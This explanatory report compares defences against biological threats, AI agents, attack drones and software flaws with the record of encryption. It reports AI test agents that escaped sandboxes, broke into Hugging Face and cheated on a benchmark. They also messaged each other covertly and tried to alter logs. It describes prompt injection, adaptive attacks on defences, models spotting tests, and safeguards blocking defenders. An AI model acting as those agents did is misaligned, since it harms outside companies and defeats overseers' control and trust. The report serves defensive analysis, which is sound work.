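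Trials of masks mostly test the effect of asking people to wear them, which is a weaker intervention than a respirator worn properly all day. In Norway, 8.9% of adults asked to wear surgical masks in public reported a respiratory infection over two weeks, compared with 12.2% of those asked not to. A campaign in Bangladeshi villages raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. The effects were modest, partly because most people in the Bangladeshi trial still didn't wear a mask. More people would probably wear one in an outbreak that was visibly killing people.

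Early warning makes every other defence more effective. If infections double every four days, an outbreak spotted 12 days sooner is an eighth of the size. Testing wastewater can reveal an outbreak before patients reach a doctor. In 2013 Israeli health officials found poliovirus in sewage, vaccinated about 900,000 children and saw no cases of paralysis.

The Israelis were looking for a known virus. To find an unknown one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in the sample, most of which comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in 10 million belongs to the virus, the laboratory must read a billion fragments to see it about 100 times. Sequencing has become cheap enough for this, but it still costs far more than a test for one known virus, and an analyst has to recognise that the new sequence is dangerous. The US has tracked Covid in sewage nationally since 2020, but the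 Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

Vaccines have the best trial results of any of these defences. In a trial with about 43,000 volunteers, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was 95% effective at preventing Covid with symptoms. The US initially paid $19.50 a dose for it. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in their first year of use.

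The difficulty with vaccines is how long they take to reach people. Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain became the first country to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Governments had recorded about 1.8 million deaths by the end of that year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants to cut the wait to 100 days by developing and testing vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. In August 2025, however, the US government began winding down about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech had developed.

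### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is a genuine researcher. Because some screening software is free, much of the cost of screening is paying staff to investigate suspicious orders.

Screening orders is the one biological defence that a fairly small number of companies could introduce for nearly everyone. It is also close to a restriction, since it works by refusing to sell. An air filter protects a room even if the building next door has none, but one supplier's screening protects nobody if the attacker can buy from another supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also costs money, so without regulation, suppliers that skip it have a cost advantage.

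The record of voluntary screening is poor. In 2023 MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past several screening programs. Screening programs need regular patches, like other security software, and the patch for this flaw caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

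*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still have a 28% chance of success. Reporting such orders therefore matters as much as refusing them, because a buyer who is visited by the FBI after a first attempt is unlikely to try again.

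The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the US White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), directed federal agencies to require their grant recipients to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

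*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, explains that under the new rules anyone with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will test the screening software instead of relying on suppliers' claims about it. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must not run a job unless an approved screener has authorised it. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

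The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market, but both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. The bills have unusually broad support. The heads of the major AI companies and some of AI's sharpest critics have signed an open letter, reposted by HEAL Security, asking for screening to be required by law.

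Specialists have mixed views of the new policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubts that NIST will have enough money for the job. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but leaves important terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that benchtop machines already in laboratories are exempt, that the policy applies only in the US, and that people can alter pathogens without synthetic DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness.

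Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the American rules without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have their own efforts. American export rules once spread weak encryption in much the same way.

### How biology compares with encryption

These defences clearly meet only one of the six conditions drawn from the encryption record. Filters, ultraviolet light and respirators meet it because they work against an unknown attacker with an unknown germ. Vaccines and DNA screening don't fully meet it, because someone has to recognise the danger first.

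Biological defences lack most of the other advantages that encryption had. Vaccine designs and screening software can be copied freely, but germicidal lamps, masks and vaccine doses cannot. No company can protect a billion people from a pathogen overnight, as WhatsApp protected its users' messages with an update. Protection also grows no faster than spending. The greatest difference is the potential harm during the rollout. Society could wait for web encryption, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions while builders were still installing the lamps.

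A ban on dangerous biological work would also leave most defences intact, because technologies such as air filters can be developed without weaponised viruses. Restrictions on AI models can hinder defensive work more, because vaccine researchers want the same help that attackers do. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Such a broad block stops far more legitimate researchers than attackers.

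### The case that defenders can win

The Wells-Riley example leaves out one feature of biology that favours defenders. An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Defenders therefore need to bring this average, called the reproduction number, below one rather than all the way to zero.

Suppose 1,000 people catch a new disease with a reproduction number of 3. If it spreads unchecked, the tenth round of transmission alone would produce about 59 million infections. If cleaner air halves transmission, masks cut the remainder by 30%, and early detection and isolation cut what is still left by 20%, the reproduction number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.84, and the outbreak dies out after a total of about 6,250 infections. None of the three measures would have stopped it alone. An attacker could still infect more people at the start, but the harm would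 then grow in proportion to the effort instead of multiplying through further spread.

These percentages are invented, and real measures overlap. Measles, with a reproduction number usually put at 12 to 18, would spread quickly despite all three. Still, the example shows how several mediocre defences can add up to a good one. The physical defences also last, because air filters still work against a new airborne virus, whereas a software patch may not stop an attacker who finds a new flaw. Clean air also prevents colds and flu every winter, so schools and employers have a reason to pay for it even if no attack comes.

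*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack is less tempting if the target can detect it, trace it and recover quickly. Such deterrence should work better on governments than on someone who simply wants to kill. The plan also keeps preventive measures, including DNA screening and rules for biological AI tools.

### Restrictions in the meantime

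The argument for keeping restrictions is mainly about time. Better air in most public buildings is years away, and even a 100-day vaccine would arrive after many rounds of infection. There is also some evidence that people are already testing the restrictions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and notes that no law required Anthropic to act. The same knowledge can serve a vaccine or a weapon, so these cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon.

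Safeguards on AI models can fail too. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused them all. Every version with the full safeguards had also refused, so the outer filters would have blocked these requests despite the flaw.

Open-weight models, which anyone can run without such filters, will weaken these restrictions over time. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. The study covers general tests and digital crimes such as voice-cloning fraud, so it does not show that the size needed for biological skills is falling as fast. If it is, limits on AI models may hold for only a few years. Limits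 on DNA could last longer, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs the material.

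## Defences against autonomous agents and autonomous weapons, 2022 to 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running programs and using online services. If a defence blocks its first attempt, it can try something else, unlike a germ caught in an air filter. Attack drones pose a similar problem, because an army that loses too many of them changes the design.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

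Engineers contain agents mostly with methods from ordinary computer security. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside it. Narrow permissions give an agent only the access its task requires, so an agent that books meetings can read a calendar but not the payroll. Agent identity means each agent has its own login, linked to a responsible person or company. An administrator can then trace an action to one agent and cancel only that agent's access. Logs record what each agent did and are ideally stored where the agent cannot edit them.

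These measures limit the damage whether an agent is faulty, is used by a criminal or has been tricked. Tricks are a particular problem for language models because they receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, so a model can treat a sentence in a web page or email as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, an agent summarising someone's inbox might follow an instruction in an email to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger.

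Developers often train models to ignore such orders, or add filters to catch them. These defences have a poor record against determined attackers. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting its attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

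A sturdier approach is to arrange the system so that untrusted text has no way to issue commands. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, works as follows:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees the emails or web pages involved.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts whatever the program needs, such as an address. It cannot send messages or use any other tool.
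3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before any step that affects the outside world, the software checks a written rule, for example that a document may go only to people who already have access to it. If the step would break the rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

On AgentDojo, a test with 97 everyday office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. That is a modest loss for a defence that does not depend on a model detecting the attack. But CaMeL enforces only the rules that someone has written. A malicious email can still make a summary wrong, and users who have to approve too many steps will stop reading the requests.

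CaMeL also assumes that the threat comes from text written by outsiders. It offers less protection when an agent breaks into a system because that seems to be the best way to finish its task.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its production systems over a weekend. AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, but Hugging Face did not know whose they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

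OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, did some of it. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers the public.

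Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. Some of ExploitGym's 898 tasks may be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model got its answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

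The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to share stolen login details and divide up the work. When one agent paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, which is much the same weakness that prompt injection exploits.

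OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. OpenAI's technical report, whose key findings it asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check, describes the warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
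| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

Hugging Face's defences worked better than the developer's. By 19 July, the company had already stopped the intrusion into its systems, told the public and called the police.

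OpenAI had logs and alerts, but its staff did not understand what they meant. The leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know that the agents were communicating, though another team had seen it in May. Agents sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of their cheating, but none of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs its monitors rely on.

The report recommends several overlapping, independent controls. Suppose an agent has to get past three controls that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the agent gets through one time in 1,000. If all three controls depend on the same login or piece of software, one failure can defeat them together, and the agent gets through one time in ten. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared a single login for the internal service that the agents took over, so its controls were less independent than they looked.

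### Why the defenders changed models

Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. A language model that sorts security alerts helped to flag the intrusion. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, many of them decoys, the company sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the records never left the company.

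The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, goes further, arguing in an opinion article for the think tank CEPA that AI defence matches AI offence as long as guardrails don't get in the way. Williamson writes that the Chinese model "succeeded in defusing the danger".

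Hugging Face's own account is more limited. The company says GLM-5.2 helped its staff understand the attack, and that staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords. It does not say how much time it lost before switching models.

The incident shows that a safeguard that judges requests by their content can block the people investigating an attack, because their material looks the same as the attacker's. Hugging Face could work around this because it had an open-weight model ready. But the incident is weak evidence against restrictions in general. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the most capable attacking model, and OpenAI had deliberately removed that model's safeguards, so ordinary limits on customers had not failed. Vetted access would also have helped the defenders. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, and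 it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. A company has to arrange this access in advance, since it can't wait for approval during a break-in.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the reputation of open models, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

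### Agents more capable than their builders

Critics of containment argue that it will fail when it matters most. Engineers can block only the routes they think of or have tools to find, and an agent better than they are at finding flaws will find some they missed. The July incident gives this argument some support, since the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

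Containment tests may also be too reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its behaviour in a sandbox is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, with and without the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. Including them could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This large improvement comes from influencing the model's behaviour, not from a stronger barrier, and it may not be enough at scale. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in 1,000, the chance of at least one attempt over 1,000 runs would still be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records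 from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Those records were already known to be bad, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in normal use.

One reply to the critics is to have AI attack the defences first. OpenAI plans to use its own models to test continually whether its barriers still hold, because engineers often open gaps by accident when they change a system. This works best if the testing model is about as capable as the one behind the barrier. The testing model must also report what it finds, which is hard to guarantee if both models were trained the same way.

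Another reply is that some barriers, such as disconnecting a computer from the network, work however clever the agent is. In July, OpenAI initially cut off all outgoing network access from the affected research environment. But people want agents to send emails, install software and buy things, and each of these needs a connection that an agent might misuse. Even an agent with no connections produces answers that people read and act on.

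A sandbox's security is also less certain than a cipher's, because a sandbox is a large collection of programs with an unknown number of flaws. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against relying on containment alone for systems far more capable than today's. It is a weaker reason to neglect containment now, because giving each test environment its own login would have made the July attack harder.

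OpenAI, too, did more than strengthen its barriers. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its weights. It now says it will slow capability development when its safeguards need time to catch up. It also expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities soon. Criminals who run such models won't sandbox them, so potential victims will have to rely on the security of their own systems.

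### Cheap drones over Ukraine

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Most drones in the Ukraine war do not fit that definition. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on such weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that the drones were mostly remotely controlled and did not cooperate with one another. The war is still the best available evidence on whether a country can defend itself against large numbers of cheap flying weapons.

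Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities in autumn 2022 with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that typically fly to a set location and explode. A Shahed is usually estimated to cost between $20,000 and $50,000. Allowing for the many that never arrive, CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the cost at roughly $350,000 per target struck, compared with around $1 million for Russia's most cost-effective missile. A Patriot interceptor missile costs over $3 million, so a defender who fires one at a Shahed spends at least 60 times as much as the attacker.

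Ukraine therefore looked for cheaper ways to shoot Shaheds down. FPRI's *Better late than never* (2026) describes machine guns on trucks, aircraft with guns, and interceptor drones, which are small, fast drones that hit or blow up the attacking drone. Interceptors cost up to $3,000 on average, according to a Defence Ministry adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). Just Security reports that interceptor drones made 70% of Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region in February 2026.

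The price of one interceptor understates the cost of stopping one Shahed, because some interceptors miss. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that front-line units received more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January. Russia launched nearly 19,000 attack drones that winter, or about 210 a day, so Ukraine was supplying about seven interceptors for every attack drone. If Ukraine had used all of them on Shaheds, it would have spent about $21,000 on interceptors per attack drone, close to the lower estimates of a Shahed's price. The true figure is probably lower, since units also keep stocks and use interceptors against reconnaissance drones, but crews and radar add to the cost. The defender has reached rough equality at best, far short of the advantage that encryption gives.

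The skill of interceptor crews matters as much as the supply of interceptors. A single Ukrainian brigade, Nemesis, made a sixth of all Shahed shootdowns in January, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026). Euromaidan Press reported in April that Ukrainian factories could make two to three times as many interceptors as the country needed, so by then interceptors were probably not what was in short supply.

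### Russia's jet-powered drones

Ukraine's drone defence improved quickly at first. The share of drones stopped had fallen during 2025 but rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which fly much faster than the propeller version and leave interceptors far less time to catch them. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces the shift to jet-powered drones through the year.

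By 30 September Ukraine was stopping a record 84% of Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). In the week of 22 to 28 November the rate fell to 77.4%, with 871 of 1,126 shot down, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The rate against other drones was still 91%. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others that got past the defences that week. Jet drones made up under 60% of the launches but nearly 80% of the drones that got through.

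All these rates come from the Ukrainian military, which has a reason to look successful, and some of them include drones that it jammed. The totals also include decoys, which carry little or no explosive and are meant to waste the defenders' time. The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for jet-powered drones at 80% in early December but called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

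At a constant interception rate, the number of drones that get through rises in proportion to the number launched, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a warship under missile attack. Russia launched about 273 drones a day in late November, though it may have been saving some for larger raids. At an overall interception rate of 83%, about 46 a day got through. DroneXL reports that Russia aims to make 1,000 Shaheds a day by the end of 2026. If it launched that many each day, 170 would get through at the same rate. Ukraine would need to stop more than 95% to hold the number at 46.

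An attacker can also switch to weapons that cheap interceptor drones can't stop, such as ballistic and hypersonic missiles. Ukraine intercepted only 26 of these from September to November, or 8% of those fired, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

### Jamming, nets and the pressure towards autonomy

Jammers drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. One transmitter can affect many drones at once, so jamming can cost much less per drone than shooting them down. However, both armies now use short-range drones controlled through a long trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Soldiers also hang nets over roads and around vehicles. Nets are cheap and catch some small drones, but they give little protection from a Shahed, whose warhead weighs 50 kilograms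 or more.

Defenders also depend on communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that interruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service run by one American company, threatened Ukraine's progress against the jets. Buterin had listed satellite internet among the technologies that make a country more resilient, but it does so only while the company that runs it keeps it working.

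Jamming encourages armies to make their drones more autonomous. If a drone can recognise a target and finish the attack alone, cutting its link to the pilot achieves little. The need to react quickly also encourages autonomy. Scharre points out that warships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s, because a crew may have too little time to react to several incoming missiles. He expects machine-controlled fighting of this kind to spread over several decades. If one side removed human approval, the other would be under pressure to do the same, even if its officers preferred to keep control.

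Scharre is more worried about a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges suspend trading when automated sales push prices down too fast, but no outside authority can suspend a war. Better interceptors would not reduce this danger, and could add to it if they also acted without human approval.

### The United Nations talks

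Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the review conference in December 2021.

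Most governments want such rules. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution on the subject, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), and 42 had already said they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft text. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. A UN transcript records that the group had agreed on the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

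The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The proposal failed, and the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from Russia and the United States. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026, but the year ended with no treaty and no mandate to negotiate one.

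Supporters could leave the consensus process and write a treaty among willing countries, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of these mines even without the United States, Russia and China. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to apply, because an inspector can recognise a landmine, but a software update may allow a drone that needed a pilot's approval to attack without it. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because the military advantages are too great.

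Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed the failure of the talks on slow diplomacy, and campaigners blamed governments that want to develop the weapons without restrictions. Good defences did not cause the failure by making a treaty unnecessary.

### How agents and drones compare with encryption

| Condition from the encryption record | Containing software agents | Stopping attack drones |
|---|---|---|
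| Attack costs outrun defence costs | Uncertain | No |
| The defence copies cheaply | Yes | Designs do, interceptors don't |
| A few actors can switch it on for everyone | Only for agents that companies host | No |
| It works against unknown attackers | Mostly | Partly |
| Failures during rollout are survivable | So far | For the country, at a heavy cost in lives |
| A ban would remove the defence itself | Partly | Only if the ban is very broad |

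Containment does fairly well on this list. A sandbox design or a set of permissions costs almost nothing to copy, and the companies that host agents can make strict settings the default for millions of customers. Narrow permissions also limit an agent regardless of why it misbehaves. The main uncertainty is whether costs will favour defenders or attackers. Removing a permission can close a whole family of attacks at once, but finding the remaining flaws gets cheaper as agents improve. Open-weight models are the larger gap, because whoever runs one chooses whether to contain it.

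A ban on capable agents would also remove some of the defence, since Hugging Face and OpenAI both use AI to find and analyse intrusions. A narrower restriction would remove much less of it. For example, OpenAI restricted access to one dangerous research model but continued to offer its other models to security teams.

Drone defence does much worse. A country has to buy interceptors, train crews and protect each city, then repeat some of this work when the attacker changes its drones' engines. Ukraine has survived, but Russian attacks of all kinds killed 534 civilians there in October 2026, according to h.ua.

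A total ban on weapons that fire without human approval would outlaw some automatic missile defences, including those on warships. Negotiators could avoid this by exempting systems that shoot only at incoming weapons and by focusing the ban on machines that choose people as targets. Ukraine could then keep its interceptors, which it would still need because a ban on autonomy would not cover a Shahed drone flying to coordinates a person had chosen.

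## AI that finds and fixes software flaws, 2024 to 2026

A software company can copy one patch to all its customers for almost nothing, whereas Ukraine has to build more interceptors for each new wave of drones. Finding the flaw and writing the fix used to be the expensive part, but AI has made both much cheaper since 2024, so getting people to install the fix is now often the hardest step.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

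DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent two years running the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code from widely used free software. The organisers had planted flaws in the code so that they could score the results. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, more than double the success rate of the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for these.

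The average task cost about $152, and DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use. But the contest was easier than real maintenance, because the judges could test each patch against a flaw they had created. The maintainer of a piece of free software first has to decide whether a reported flaw is genuine, and then whether the fix will break something else.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger result for Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that looks for possible flaws, confirms they are real, determines whether they can be exploited and writes patches. One run produced patches for 948 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, for $1.2 million. Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280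 per flaw. With the same set-up, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for only 166, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

These flaws let someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it, so a stranger on the internet would need another way in first. Still, $1,280 is a small sum for a ransomware gang. Defenders have to fix all 948 flaws, because an attacker with the same model would need only one. By early November OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

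### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on what these tools do outside contests comes from Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected defenders early use of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used the programme's launch to compare companies with and without the model.

Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than its predecessors, although Anthropic had not trained it specially for that. It solved 73% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network.

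On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced 12 launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Some had already been using the model for several weeks. The partners could use it for defensive work on their own software and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

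Mosk compared the launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China, so none of the Chinese firms could have joined Glasswing. Mosk measured how much each group's monthly count of disclosed flaws changed after the launch and compared the two changes. This method would attribute a doubling in the Glasswing firms' count to model access if the Chinese firms' count stayed level, but not if it also doubled.

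The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws per firm each month, from a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI finds easily because they tend to crash the program. The average firm's own staff went from finding about four flaws a month to 32.

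The Chinese firms are not a close match for the Glasswing firms. They averaged less than one flaw a month, five of them account for about two thirds of the group's total, and Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk therefore made a second comparison with 26 large firms outside China, including security companies, chipmakers and banks. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to this group. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, so it misses the months when the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose most. This smaller figure is probably a better guide to how much access increased disclosures at a large Western company in the first two months, and nobody has a good estimate for later months.

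Anthropic picked the makers of some of the world's most important software rather than a random sample of firms. These companies have large security teams and could make good use of the model, so a small company might get much less from it. Still, the gap between the two groups had not been growing before the launch partners got the model, and when Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared.

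Among the flaws that companies disclosed, Mosk found no sign that the number of discoveries had overwhelmed the people who write the fixes. Companies took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on outsiders' findings. The groups that package Linux for users still took a median of one day to ship a fix.

But Anthropic reported in May that its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them not yet disclosed. The extra disclosures Mosk measured come to about 470 a month across the 13 firms. At that pace, 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months to publish. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of organisations, but it suggests that a large backlog of undisclosed flaws was waiting for fixes.

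### What attackers and outside researchers did

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so Mosk checked how many of the disclosed flaws attackers later exploited, and how many were zero-days, meaning attackers were already exploiting them when they became public.

| Outcome for the Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
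| Share exploited within a month | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 percentage points, from 1.9% |
| Share that were zero-days | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number exploited | Too few cases to estimate reliably | No clear change |

An increase in disclosed flaws can explain most of the fall in the shares, even if defenders prevented no attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls below 0.9%. The number of exploited flaws did stay at about 6.5 a month, so Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive.

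The result is still mildly encouraging, because the firms published hundreds of extra flaws without any visible increase in attacks on their products. The figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. It may also be too early to see a benefit. Attackers probably had most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 ready before Glasswing launched, so if it is depriving them of new ones, they should use fewer later.

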